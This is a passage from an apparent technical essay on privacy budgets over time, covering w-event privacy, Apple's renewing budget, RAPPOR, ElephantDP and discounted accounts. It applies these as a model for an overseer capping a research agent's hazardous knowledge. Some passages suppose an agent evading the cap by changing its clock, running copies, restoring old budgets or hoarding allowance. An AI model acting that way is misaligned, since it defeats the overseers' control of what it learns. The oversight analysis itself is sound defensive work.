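- At step 4, the spending from step 1 has left the window. Only the ε/8 from step 3 still counts, which leaves 3ε/8 available, and the curator spends 3ε/16.

The curator thus spends more at step 4 than at step 3, despite having published more by then. The table also includes the ε/6 that each comparison uses and a running total since the start.

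| Step | Available for publishing | Spent on publishing | Total loss in the last three steps | Total loss since step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε/2 | ε/4 | 0.42ε | 0.42ε |
| 2 | ε/4 | 0 | 0.58ε | 0.58ε |
| 3 | ε/4 | ε/8 | 0.88ε | 0.88ε |
| 4 | 3ε/8 | 3ε/16 | 0.81ε | 1.23ε |
| 5 | 3ε/16 | 0 | 0.81ε | 1.40ε |
| 6 | 5ε/16 | 0 | 0.69ε | 1.56ε |

The theorem limits the fourth column, but the last column has no limit. It rises even at steps 5 and 6, when the curator publishes nothing new, because the comparisons continue.

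In Budget Absorption, every step starts with an equal publishing share of ε/(2w). If the curator skips some steps, the next publication can use their shares, but the curator must then stay silent for as many steps as the publication absorbed. With w = 3, each share is ε/6. Suppose the curator publishes at step 1 and skips step 2. The publication at step 3 can use ε/3, and the curator must stay silent at step 4 but can publish again at step 5 with ε/6. Without the silence, the losses in steps 3 to 5 would total 7ε/6 and exceed the window's limit of ε. This form of rollover stays within the limit because the curator pauses after a larger publication.

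*MTSP-LDP* (2025), a scheme for services that publish several kinds of statistics from one stream, also assigns half the budget in equal shares and distributes the other half as the stream develops. Like the original theorem, its proof covers the loss in any window of w steps but not over longer periods.

### Does the curator stay below the limit?

Budget Distribution always leaves half of the available publishing budget unspent, so the curator never quite reaches the limit. The safety margin this gives an overseer nearly disappears when demand is high. If the data change enough that the curator publishes at every step, spending on publications settles at ε/(2(w + 1)) per step. The privacy loss per window, including comparisons, is then 88% of ε for w = 3 and 99.6% of ε for w = 120. Under Budget Absorption, a curator who publishes at every step uses exactly ε in every window.

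The spending scheme creates the reserve in Budget Distribution, since the window alone would let the curator spend the whole budget. Kellaris and colleagues want an ideal scheme to be able to spend up to ε in any w consecutive steps. They have no reason to leave budget unspent, because doing so makes the statistics less accurate and the guarantee is the same at 60% of ε as at 100%.

In their experiments, Budget Absorption did better than Budget Distribution. The experiments used ten days of traffic data from 25,936 roads in Rome and 88 days of visits to the 1998 football World Cup website. Budget Absorption's relative error was between 3% and 14% in all settings, and up to ten times smaller than Uniform's on the Rome data. Its lead over Budget Distribution grew with the length of the window. In a longer window, Budget Distribution halves its remaining budget more times, and spent budget takes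 longer to become available again.

These results are weak evidence about how an AI agent would behave, because a curator follows a fixed program and doesn't seek more. They do show that a designer who wants the most from a sliding window will have the curator spend close to the limit when there is enough worth publishing. The window usefully leads the designer to be selective about when to spend, but this lowers total spending only in quiet periods.

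### The total after many windows

Kellaris and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their guarantee, which is that it doesn't hide several separate event sequences belonging to the same person. Suppose w covers three weeks and a patient spends two weeks in hospital in January and another two in July. The privacy loss is at most ε for each stay, 2ε for both together, and kε for k such stays.

For someone who appears in the stream all the time, the total depends on its length. A stream of T steps contains about T/w separate windows, so the loss over the whole stream can reach about

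(T/w) × ε.

Under Uniform, this bound is the exact sum of the losses at each step. In the Rome experiment, ε was 1 and the shortest window had 40 steps of ten minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. The data covered 1,442 steps, about 36 windows, so the bound for a commuter who was on the road throughout is about 36. At a loss of 36, the privacy factor is e^36, more than a million billion, which provides no practical protection.

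This is a worst-case bound, and an observer may learn far less. But repeated releases can slowly reveal some facts. Suppose a service publishes one count per night for a small street, using Uniform with ε = 1 and a window of 30 nights. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 42 people. An observer knows that all the other residents are at home every night and wants to find out whether one more person lives there. Averaging the counts from one window reduces the standard deviation to about 8, which still hides one person well. Averaging over 1,800 nights, or about five years, reduces it to 1, and the observer can make a fair guess even though every window satisfied the rule.

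Over 360 nights, the losses in this example add up to 12. Under the relaxed definition in Smith's lecture notes, the standard formula gives a total of about 3.7 if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million. This total is lower because random noise from separate publications partly cancels out. A research agent's findings usually contain no deliberate noise, so an overseer can't count on the same reduction.

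Better schemes reduce the error, but a person's privacy loss can still add up from one window to the next. In *Dual Utilization of Perturbation for Stream Data Publication under Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025), each user's device adds noise before sending anything and corrects for that noise in its next report, which makes the collected data more accurate. It still spends ε/w at each step, so the total after many windows is the same as under Uniform. *LDP-IDS* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2022) divides the users instead of the budget, because dividing the budget increases the error especially sharply when devices add their own noise. Separate groups take turns to report, and each report can use the full budget. A person's loss can still reach ε in one window and ε again in the next.

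### Windows set for each person

All these schemes apply one window and one budget to everybody. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy*, point out that this can be wasteful. In their example, 98 of 100 drivers need protection over at most 4 steps and the other two need it over 8. To protect those two, the curator has to set w = 8 for everyone, which raises the squared error under Uniform from 32 to 128.

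Their solution starts by choosing one privacy loss, θ, for the whole publication. People who permit at least θ at that step always enter the count. A person who permits only a smaller loss, ε_i, enters it with probability

(e^(ε_i) − 1)/(e^θ − 1).

The chance of being left out makes up for the weaker noise. Suppose two people permit a loss of 0.1, five permit 0.4 and three permit 0.8. If the curator sets θ to 0.1, everyone is included, but the large noise gives a squared error of 200. With θ at 0.4, each of the two strictest people has about a 21% chance of being included, and the squared error falls to about 15. Raising θ to 0.8 leaves out so many people that the error rises again.

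Du and colleagues combined this method with the two adaptive schemes and tested them on taxi journeys in Beijing, check-ins on the location app Foursquare, and three artificial streams. The personalised form of Budget Distribution averaged 68% less error than the original on the real data. The personalised form of Budget Absorption had 24.9% less error than the original on the artificial data but did slightly worse on the real data.

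*Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also lets people change their requirements at every step. A person can set one limit for a window that ends now and another for a window that starts now. On average, this version of Budget Distribution had 62.7% less error than the original on the taxi data and 85.8% less on the Foursquare data. On the artificial streams, the corresponding version of Budget Absorption reduced the error by 53.6% to 66.6%.

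Much of this improvement comes from permission to reveal more. In the 2025 tests, the original schemes had to give everyone the smallest budget and the longest window, while the personalised schemes gave many people larger budgets or shorter windows. At the default settings, the strictest person permitted a privacy loss of 0.6 in 120 steps and the least strict permitted 1 in 40, so the latter's lifetime total could grow five times as fast. People had agreed to these limits, and the statistics did become more accurate, but the smaller errors are not evidence that anyone's total privacy loss fell.

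The exact percentages also deserve some caution. According to the University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms*, a project that tests the main schemes with common software, the field has no established standard for comparing schemes, and existing results are hard to compare. The rankings vary between tests. Budget Absorption beat Budget Distribution throughout the 2014 experiments, but in the 2026 tests on taxi data with a window of 40 steps, its error was 80% higher than Budget Distribution's.

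An overseer could use the idea of setting different limits for different subjects. Methods for making toxins could have a long window and a small allowance, and software flaws a shorter window and a larger allowance. An experiment that involves both subjects would have to stay within both limits, because the overseer can't randomly omit one subject from the result the way a curator can omit a person from a count.

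Neither personalised method limits the lifetime total. Du and colleagues write that their guarantees cover a bounded window, not a person's whole trajectory through an endless stream, and that they did not aim to solve that problem. Their rules would let a person get a lifetime limit by lengthening the backward window at every step so that it always reached the start of the stream. But after t steps, the average budget per step would be at most ε/t. Under an even split, the noise in each count would be at least t/ε and would keep growing as long as the service ran, which is the problem w-event privacy was meant to avoid.

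## Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple ran a renewing privacy budget on a very large scale. In June 2016, it announced that its devices would use differential privacy to report which emoji and new words people typed. In Apple's version, local differential privacy, each device adds noise to a record before sending it, so Apple's servers never receive the raw data. Apple did not say how much privacy loss it allowed. Tang and colleagues worked this out in 2017 by reverse-engineering macOS 10.12, then the current Mac operating system. They found that the budget refilled over time, with no cap on how much could accumulate.

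### How the allowance worked

Tang and colleagues decompiled the program that handled the reports and ran it under a debugger. They also read its database and changed its settings to see what happened to the reports. Their experiments covered only emoji and new words, because nothing else reliably triggered the system on macOS. The other figures come mainly from configuration files.

When a user who had opted in typed an emoji, the computer added noise to a record of it and stored the result. Every 18 hours, a background task chose some of the stored records and put them into a report for Apple. Each category of data had a balance, which fell by one for every record sent. Another task topped up the balances, daily for most categories and weekly for health data. A computer that had been asleep for several days received the missed top-ups when it woke.

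The balance counted records, although records differed in cost. A new word had a privacy loss of 2 and an emoji had a privacy loss of 1, but each reduced its balance by one. The permitted daily loss for a category is therefore the loss per record multiplied by the number of records in the daily top-up. Apple had initially announced four uses:

| Data | Privacy loss per record | Records added to the balance each day | Permitted loss per day |
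|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep links (links to a particular place inside an app) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

In practice, neither macOS 10.12.3 nor iOS 10.1.1 could reach 16. Deep links did not yet work on macOS, so the daily maximum there was 6. They did work on iOS 10.1.1, but iPhones could send only one new word a day, so the maximum was 2 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 14.

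A privacy loss of 1 or 2 per record is within the range researchers normally use, but the daily losses add up. Over a year, the permitted total was 2,190 on macOS and 5,110 on iOS, and the full 16 a day would have allowed 5,840. These are worst-case bounds, but at totals this large the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

### Twenty days without an emoji

Unused allowance stayed in the balance. Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who opts in and then types no emoji for 20 days, building up a balance of 20. The user then types two emoji in each of ten languages in one day. Each report can include only one emoji record per language, so the computer sends ten records that day and ten the next. The privacy loss is 10 on each of those two days, although the allowance grows by only 1 a day.

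The limit per language slowed how quickly someone could spend a large balance. Someone who typed emoji in only one language could send one record per report, or about four every three days. Three new units arrived in the same time, so a balance of 20 would last about 60 days. An overseer who lets a research agent save its allowance could add a similar limit. In the worked example, unlimited rollover let the agent save 50 units and spend them all on day 121. If the agent could spend at most 1 unit a day, spending those 50 units would take 50 days, which would give a reviewer time to intervene.

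A busy device could still reach its limit under the daily budget. If someone typed more emoji than the balance covered, the computer chose records at random until it had used up the balance. If someone rarely typed emoji, the balance kept growing and the limit had no effect. The research agents in the worked example showed the same two patterns.

Apple could also raise the allowance without telling anyone. Between macOS 10.12.1 and 10.12.3, it doubled the number of new words a computer could report each day. Tang and colleagues found that a test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29. Emoji accounted for 19 of the increase, because the phone could now send ten records with a loss of 2 each instead of one record with a loss of 1. New reports about websites accounted for the other 10.

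Apple took precautions against tampering. The program rejected any setting above 2 for the loss per record, and changing the computer's clock did not bring the next top-up forward. A research agent that controls its own computer might also try changing the clock, so its overseer would need to use a clock the agent can't change.

### Apple's reply

Apple disputed how the researchers had added up the losses. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said the total assumed it could connect all the data from one user. It said it did not link different types of data or build profiles of people over time, and that it limited storage and discarded identifying information such as IP addresses. The researchers answered that users then had to trust Apple, whereas differential privacy is supposed to give a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on trust.

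Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrated the danger with a medical condition that affects one person in a million. At a privacy loss of 14, a report can multiply the odds that someone has the condition by e^14, or about 1.2 million. An analyst who started with odds of one in a million would then think the person slightly more likely than not to have it. A second report the next day could make the analyst almost certain.

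McSherry's example exaggerates how fast the loss could build up because it applies the whole daily allowance to one fact, which Apple's system did not do. Ten of the 14 units were for deep links, and the macOS settings for health data permitted a loss of only 2 a week. At that rate, the odds would take about seven weeks to become even, but they would still become even because the allowance renews each week. Apple also says its health reports cover which types of health data people edit, not the health information itself.

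Apple's reply works only if all of its parts hold. If Apple never links emoji with deep links, nobody has to add the losses from the two categories together. But the loss for emoji alone still grows every day, so Apple must also be unable to tell that Monday's emoji and Tuesday's came from the same person. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how the system prevented such linking as of 2017. Devices sent records without a device identifier or the time of the event. The server then removed the IP addresses, shuffled the records and discarded any association between them.

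Deleting old records helps less, because Apple keeps them for much longer than a day. The maximum is three months in Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* and 18 months in another edition, *Differential Privacy*. Both editions permit one emoji record a day with a loss of 4. If Apple could link one person's emoji records, their total loss could reach about 360 after three months, or about 2,200 after 18. Deletion alone would justify a daily refill only if Apple deleted each day's records, and anything it had inferred about the person from them, before the next day's arrived.

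These measures probably protect people. The digital rights group Access Now criticises Apple's use of the term differential privacy, but judges that even malicious employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about a single user. Its *Differential privacy, part 3* nevertheless concludes that the privacy loss, measured by epsilon, has no limit in the long run. Apple acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about their activity.

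Apple is in effect replying that the observer doesn't keep the old records together or combine them. An overseer can't say this of a research agent, whose work is to remember and combine findings.

### What Apple has published since

Apple's later documents set larger allowances than Tang and colleagues found. The edition with 18-month storage allows a total of 38 a day across all uses. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, converts Apple's published limits into daily losses that total 54. This total is higher because the list gives 16 a day instead of 8 each for new words and for websites that play videos automatically. At 54 a day, the permitted total after a year is 19,710.

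Apple has since extended differential privacy to Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* explains how Apple learns which requests people commonly make when creating custom emoji. Apple checks whether a particular fragment of a request has appeared on randomly chosen devices, which sometimes return a random answer. It sets the noise high enough that it can't discover a term until hundreds of people have used it. For email, a device reports which of several artificial messages is most similar to a sample of the user's recent mail.

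The post gives no epsilon, daily limit or lifetime total for either feature. A threshold of hundreds of people protects unusual requests, but a user can't learn from it how much a device may reveal over several years of answering. Apple held research workshops on privacy in 2025 and 2026, but the summary by Apple (2025) lists only talks and papers, with no figures for the company's own budgets. As of October 2026, Apple doesn't seem to have published a lifetime limit for any of these features.

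### Chrome's permanent budgets

Google had already built a system with a privacy budget that did not refill. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the system, which collected statistics from users of the Chrome browser. It was based on an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. The person answering secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second flip decides whether they answer yes or no. The answer is true 75% of the time, and the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1.

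This protection fails if the survey asks the same person repeatedly with new coin flips. If 75 of 100 answers are yes, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1 in 10^24. RAPPOR prevents this by having the browser draw one noisy answer for each value, store it and base every later report on it. An observer who collects enough reports can work out the stored answer, but that answer may be false. Each report also gets fresh noise, which makes it harder to recognise a user by the stored answer.

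The privacy loss for a repeated value therefore approaches a fixed limit, even though the browser never stops reporting. Access Now examined Chrome's code and found 135 statistics that Chrome could report this way. For 107 of them, the privacy loss was 2.04 for a single report and at most 4.39 for any number of reports about the same value. The other 28 had higher limits of 3.15 for a single report and 7.78 in total.

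These budgets were permanent, but each covered only one value of one statistic. A different value got its own budget, however closely the two were related. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme case of a daily question about someone's age in days. The answer changes every day, so the browser draws new noise each time, and an observer can combine the reports to find the person's age. Chrome also gave related statistics separate budgets. Access Now gives the example of a website that shows a banner for an app. Chrome for Android reported the site once when the banner appeared and again, under another statistic, when the user dismissed it. Both reports revealed that the user had visited the site.

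Apple handled related data better, since all emoji shared one budget whatever the language, but Chrome had the better rule for time. Even so, a Chrome user who reported one value for each of the 135 statistics could have a total privacy loss of about 688, as much as Apple's allowance of 16 a day would permit in 43 days. Google has since retired RAPPOR, according to Ted.

An overseer could borrow Chrome's rule and let an agent reread a hazardous paper without using more of its budget, since the agent already knows the paper's contents. But a second paper on the same method would need to draw on the same budget, as Apple's emoji did.

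### New budget only for new data

Sage, the system by Lécuyer and colleagues that gives each block of data its own budget, also renews its budget without resetting anything. Suppose a company sets a ceiling of 1 per daily block and trains a new model every day on the latest four blocks, with a privacy loss of 0.25 per model. Each block reaches its ceiling after four models, and the company stops using it. If no data arrives for a month, the company gets no new budget for that month, whereas Apple's balance grew by 20 over 20 days in which the user typed no emoji.

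Sage also makes a stricter assumption about the observer. Lécuyer and colleagues assume that an adversary can access every model that leaves the company's trusted systems. Their guarantee covers all these models together, including future ones, and does not depend on anyone deleting or separating what Sage has released.

Andersson and colleagues cite Apple's system as an example of the budget resets they criticise, which can multiply the worst-case privacy loss by the number of resets if a system reuses old data. They propose letting the protection of each item weaken gradually as it ages. Apple's devices did not literally reuse old records, because they added noise to each record once and deleted it after sending it. A new word entered the system only the first time a user typed it, so its privacy loss stayed at 2. But a user with a favourite emoji produced new records of the same habit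 every day, so the loss for that habit could keep growing for as long as the user took part.

LinkedIn's *Labor Market Insights* are a clearer case of reuse. They include a monthly report on the skills of people in popular jobs, and each report covers the previous five years of data. Ted's figures imply a privacy loss of 0.1 per report. If a member's skills stay the same for five years, the same skills data enters 60 reports, and the total loss reaches 6. Monthly data does not help, because most of it repeats the previous month's facts.

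Sage with daily blocks is similarly weak at protecting lasting habits. A budget that renews as new data arrives works best for events that happen once. Hazardous knowledge, such as a method for making a toxin, is more like a habit or skill.

### Restarts that refill the budget

Any budget depends on a reliable record of past spending. Tang and colleagues twice saw a balance on macOS jump, for no reason they could identify, to the number of days since the computer had created the budget. For emoji, where the budget grows by one a day, that is roughly the balance a user would have if they had never sent a record. The researchers suspected that Apple's server might have triggered the change. They also found that anyone with full administrator rights could edit the balance directly.

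In *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024), Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues studied this problem in systems that answer questions about a private database. Of the nine existing systems they compared, only one kept its budget in permanent storage. Some had no overall budget, and others kept it in working memory, where a crash would erase it. Permanent storage is not enough if an attacker controls it. The attacker can restart the system with an older copy of the budget, which doesn't count later answers, or start several copies of the system that each have the full remaining budget. Every answer still contains the right amount of noise, but the attacker gets enough answers to average the noise away.

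The ElephantDP system runs inside protected hardware and keeps the current budget in a separate trusted service. The service numbers each update and accepts only the next number in sequence, so an old copy of the budget can't pass as the current one. ElephantDP also deducts a question's privacy loss from the budget before it releases the answer. If it released the answer first, an attacker could crash it before the deduction and ask again. It saves the answer along with the new budget, because recalculating after a crash would produce different noise and give the attacker a second noisy answer about the same data. With these protections, queries took between 1.1 and 3.2 times as long as in an insecure version.

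AI agents are routinely copied and restarted, so an overseer would need similar protection. If ten copies of the research agent each had a budget of 10 units, they could collect 100 units in total and share their notes. Restoring an agent from an older copy is harmless if its memory and notes return to their earlier state along with its budget. If only the budget does, the agent gets an unscheduled refill.

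Deducting from the budget in advance would be harder for a research agent than for ElephantDP, which can calculate a question's privacy loss without looking at the data. An experiment's hazard often becomes clear only from its result. The overseer would have to reserve enough allowance for the worst plausible result, then return the unused part after a reviewer had examined the actual result.

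## Accounts that discount old disclosures

A service that publishes statistics for years can give old data less weight in them, count old privacy losses at less than their full size, or openly promise less protection for old data. Researchers have tried all three, but only giving old data less weight keeps the total privacy loss within a fixed limit.

### Old data with less influence

In *Private Sums on Decayed Streams*, Bolot, Fawaz and colleagues (2011) start from monitoring dashboards, whose users care more about recent data than about the distant past. One of their statistics is a count in which every event fades at a steady rate. If x_t is 1 when an event happens at step t and 0 otherwise, the service publishes a noisy version of

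F(t) = x_t + αx_(t−1) + α²x_(t−2) + …,

where α is a number slightly below 1.

The fading limits the privacy loss from any one event. Suppose the service adds fresh Laplace noise with an average size of b to each report. An event of age k changes the report by α^k, so the privacy loss from that report is α^k/b. Over all the reports the service will ever publish, the losses add up to at most

(1 + α + α² + …)/b = 1/(b(1 − α)).

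Noise with an average size of 1/(ε(1 − α)) therefore keeps the total at or below ε, even if an observer stores every report.

With α = 0.99 and ε = 1, this noise averages 100. The count can't exceed 100, so the reports would be nearly useless. Bolot and colleagues need much less noise because they add it to stored partial sums instead of to each report. Their simplest case is a count of events in the latest W steps. With W = 1,024, the service keeps partial sums over stretches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 steps, adds noise to each of them once, and assembles every report from them. An event enters only 11 partial sums, so noise averaging 11/ε on each is enough. Fresh noise in each report would have to average 1,024/ε, because each event appears in 1,024 successive reports. At ε = 1, the error in a report assembled from partial sums has a standard deviation of at most about 71, in a count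 that can reach 1,024.

These schemes discount the data and not the privacy loss, so an event from years ago keeps the same protection as one from today. Andersson and colleagues credit a 2013 conference version of the work with the idea of privacy with expiration, in which protection weakens as data ages. That version had an algorithm only for the extreme case where data loses all protection after a set time.

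In the 2011 schemes, the total stays limited because an event's effect on what the observer sees fades over time. The overseer of a research agent can't rely on similar fading, since the agent can use last year's findings as fully as yesterday's.

### Farokhi's discounted account

*Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon* (Farokhi, 2019) moved the discount from the data to the account. Farokhi considers a dataset with one row per person, such as a household's electricity readings, where each row gains an entry at every time step. He wants to protect the whole row, not just a single entry.

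Let ρ(k) be the privacy loss from report k. Ordinary differential privacy holds if these losses sum to at most ε. Equal losses would add up without limit, so later reports need more and more noise to keep the total within ε. In one schedule that Farokhi derives, the noise grows with the square of k, so the hundredth report has 10,000 times the noise of the first.

Farokhi's definition instead multiplies a loss of age k by α^k and requires, at every step t,

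ρ(t) + αρ(t − 1) + α²ρ(t − 2) + … ≤ ε.

With α = 1, this is the ordinary rule. With α below 1, constant noise suffices. Suppose every report has a loss of ε(1 − α). After t reports, the account stands at

ε(1 − α)(1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) = ε(1 − α^t),

which is always less than ε. The privacy loss from Laplace noise is Δ/b, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change the answer. The curator can therefore use noise of b = Δ/(ε(1 − α)) for as long as the service runs.

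With ε = 1 and α = 0.99, each report has a loss of 0.01 and the account never exceeds 1. But the plain sum of the losses reaches 1 after 100 reports and 100 after 10,000 reports. A loss of 100 corresponds to a privacy factor of about 10^43, compared with 2.7 for a loss of 1. (The decaying account in the worked example stays level while the stock climbs for the same reason.)

The discounted limit implies an ordinary guarantee over short stretches. In any 100 steps, a curator who starts with an empty account can spend 1 at once and then replace the 0.01 that decays at each of the other 99 steps, so the unweighted sum is at most 1.99. The guarantee weakens steadily over longer stretches. Farokhi's definition limits a weighted sum, which doesn't by itself bound what an observer can infer from all the reports together. He leaves the effect of discounting on an adversary's knowledge to future work.

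### Less noise and more loss

Farokhi tested the method on smart-meter data from 300 Australian homes with solar panels, using readings from July 2012 to June 2013. The curator publishes the homes' average consumption each day. One home's consumption can change by at most 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which changes the average by at most 0.67. With ε = 1, his formula gives the following noise:

| α per day | Average noise in each report | Highest possible discounted account | Plain sum of losses after 365 days |
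|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 kWh | 1 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 67 kWh | 1 | 3.65 |
| 0.999 | 667 kWh | 1 | 0.365 |

A stronger discount makes the reports more accurate only by allowing a larger loss. Cutting the noise to a tenth raises the loss per report tenfold. A curator who knew that the service would end after 365 days could use constant noise of 243 kWh and hold the plain sum at 1. With α = 0.99, the noise is smaller by a factor of 3.65, and the year's loss is larger by the same factor. Farokhi acknowledges that the guarantee weakens as the discount gets stronger.

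He also considers hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have found to describe how people and animals weigh delayed gains and losses. It gives a loss of age k a weight of 1/(1 + βk), where β sets the strength of the discount. These weights fall so slowly with age that their sum has no limit, so constant noise is no longer enough, but Farokhi shows that noise that grows with the square root of the number of reports is. With ε = 1 and β = 0.01, his formula gives a plain sum of about 13 after 10,000 reports, compared with 100 for the exponential account with α = 0.99. The plain sum still grows without limit, however, and after 10,000 reports the noise is 15 times as large as the exponential account's.

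### When old disclosures matter less

Farokhi justifies the discount by noting that people move house and change their habits. He cites an official survey in which 43% of people in Australia had moved within the previous five years, so their old addresses may no longer be sensitive. He adds that people often do little to protect their data even when protection is cheap, which fits a tendency to discount privacy losses.

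The survey also implies that 57% still lived at the same address, yet with α = 0.99 per day, a loss from disclosing that address five years ago keeps only about one hundred-millionth of its weight. The harm from an old loss may be much larger than people's behaviour suggests. Farokhi distinguishes what people do from what they say they want, and suggests that someone could choose a discount that makes almost no difference over a lifetime. However, for daily reports over 80 years, keeping the oldest loss at 90% of its weight takes nearly 2,800 times as much noise as α = 0.99.

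Discounting a hazardous finding is justified if the finding actually becomes less useful at about the rate the account assumes. A software flaw meets this condition only roughly, because users may install the fix within a week or never. The technique the agent used to find the flaw may also work on other programs that nobody has fixed.

A lasting finding, such as a physical principle behind a weapon, may even become more dangerous with age, for instance if the necessary equipment becomes cheaper. The overseer should set α to 1 for such findings, which turns their account into a lifetime cap.

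Using one discount for everything can hide a large stock of lasting knowledge. Suppose half of what the agent learns in the worked example consists of software flaws whose danger fades at the account's rate, and the other half never becomes less dangerous. On day 360, the decaying account still stands at 10, but the true danger is about 70: 65 from the lasting half and 5 from the flaws. The true danger passes the threshold of 50 on day 241. Although the discount is right for half of the findings, the crossing comes only four months later than it would if all the findings were lasting.

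### A published schedule for weaker protection

Andersson and colleagues also assume that old data is less sensitive, but they put this assumption into the guarantee. They study a service that receives one item per step, each a 0 or a 1, and publishes a running count. Let x and x′ be two streams that differ only in an item that arrived d steps ago, and let A(x) be everything the service has published so far. Their guarantee is

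Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·g(d)) × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs. The expiration function g(d) sets how much loss the service concedes once an item is d steps old. It may rise or stay level but never fall, since an observer doesn't unlearn earlier reports. If g(d) is always 1, the guarantee is ordinary differential privacy.

The simplest algorithm adds fresh noise of 1/ε to every count. It leaves out the newest item, so an item that is d steps old has affected d reports, and the loss is

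g(d) = d.

Their better algorithm shares noise between reports. It divides time into intervals of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and draws one noise value for each interval. The count at each step includes the noise from every interval that contains that step. Step 6, for example, lies in the intervals [6], [6, 7] and [4, 7], so its count has three noise values. Neighbouring counts share some of these values, which prevents an observer from averaging the noise away.

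To see how this limits the loss, suppose the item at step 3 changes from 0 to 1. Every count from step 3 onward rises by 1. The published counts up to step 6 would still be the same if the noise for [3], [4, 5] and [6] had each been 1 lower, because these three intervals cover steps 3 to 6 without overlapping. Each shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the total loss is at most 3ε. In general, the proof needs at most two intervals of each length to cover the steps since the item arrived, which gives

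g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2.

The logarithm is to base 2 because the intervals double in length.

At d = 1,000, the fresh-noise algorithm allows a loss of 1,000ε and the shared-noise algorithm about 21.9ε. The comparison slightly favors the shared-noise algorithm, because each of its counts after 1,000 steps contains ten noise values instead of one, which makes the standard deviation of its error about 3.2 times as large. If the fresh-noise algorithm used enough noise to match this error, it would still allow a loss of about 316ε. Logarithmic growth also slows sharply with age. As an item ages from 1,000 steps to a million, g(d) rises only from about 22 to about 42.

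This small figure applies to one item. Someone who contributes an item at each of 1,000 steps could face a combined worst-case loss of about 19,000ε, so a lasting habit is still hard to protect.

### How accurate the counts can be

Both algorithms have an error bound of the same order. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the largest error in T counts is

O(log(T/β)/ε),

which means that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of this expression. For ordinary differential privacy, the best bound that Andersson and colleagues knew of grows with the square of log T.

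They can also adjust how the loss grows. In the general version, g(d) grows roughly like the logarithm of d raised to a power λ. A larger λ permits more loss for old items and allows more accurate counts. The service can also delay every item by B steps, so reports reveal nothing about an item during that time. The counts are then up to B too low, in addition to the error from the noise.

A delay may suit some hazardous material better than a discount does. If an agent wants to read about a software flaw that users will repair within a few months, the overseer can withhold the details until they have done so. This doesn't work for a flaw the agent discovers on its own, because it already knows the details.

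Andersson and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat. If all T counts are within C of the truth with a probability of at least 2/3, then

ε × [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(2C − 1)] ≥ ln(T/(6C)).

A service with accurate counts must accept some minimum loss soon after each item arrives. To keep a million counts within 10 of their true values, the loss it accepts must average at least 0.49 over ages 0 to 19.

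The proof compares a stream of zeros with many other streams, each with a block of 2C ones in a different place. An accurate service must produce recognisably different counts for each. A strong privacy guarantee would require the service to produce each of these sets of counts with substantial probability when given the stream of zeros. The sets don't overlap, so with enough blocks the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

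The lower bound covers only the first 2C steps, so it doesn't show that the loss must keep growing afterwards. When the paper appeared, it was an open problem whether ordinary differential privacy, where the loss doesn't grow, could achieve the same order of accuracy.

### Visible growth and hidden growth

Andersson and colleagues compare their algorithm with a model of the budget resets they criticise. The model divides the stream into rounds and gives each item a main budget in the round in which it arrives. In every later round, the item is part of a total for the past, which costs a tenth as much. For a fair comparison, they set the noise so that all methods have the same mean squared error over a million steps. Their published settings imply these worst-case losses for one item, with λ = 1 for the schedule:

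| Age of the item | Reset every 127 steps | Reset every 1,023 steps | Logarithmic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 steps | 6.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 582 | 108 | 8.2 |

Resets protect new items better than the logarithmic schedule does, and with long rounds they still have lower losses after 10,000 steps. But their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the logarithmic schedule eventually has much lower losses. A different split between new and old data reduces the final loss for the longer rounds from 108 to about 49, but raises the loss for new items from about 1.2 to 4.5.

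With the shorter rounds, an operator who looks only at the current round's budget never sees more than 0.8, even when the item's total loss has reached 582. Farokhi's account also hides growth, since it can be just below 1 when the plain sum is 100. With an expiration function, the operator must state in advance how much loss an item will have suffered after a year or ten years, so people can object to the schedule before they hand over their data.

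An overseer could publish a similar schedule for a research agent's knowledge, giving the total hazard the agent may hold after 30 days, a year and five years. The total wouldn't grow at the same slow logarithmic rate, because that rate depends on noise that the service adds and shares between reports. If the agent collects 10 units of lasting knowledge every 30 days, an accurate schedule has to show 120 units after 360 days. Anyone who knew that the danger threshold was 50 units could see, before the agent started work, that it would pass the threshold within a year.

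## Rate limits and daily submission caps

Rate limits cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Engineers built them for burdens like server load, which disappears as soon as the requests stop, whereas old disclosures don't always matter less with time. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, part of the company's documentation for software developers, says they protect the service against abuse such as deliberate flooding, give customers fair access, and keep the total load manageable. All three purposes depend on what customers are sending now, so enforcing the limits doesn't require a record of the answers they received last month.

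### How a server keeps count

The fixed-window program from the worked example keeps one counter per customer and stores which minute the count belongs to, so that the server can tell when a new minute has begun. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, the sliding-window program's log holds up to 60 recent requests per customer. When the log is full, the server refuses the next request and can use the oldest entry to calculate how long the customer has to wait.

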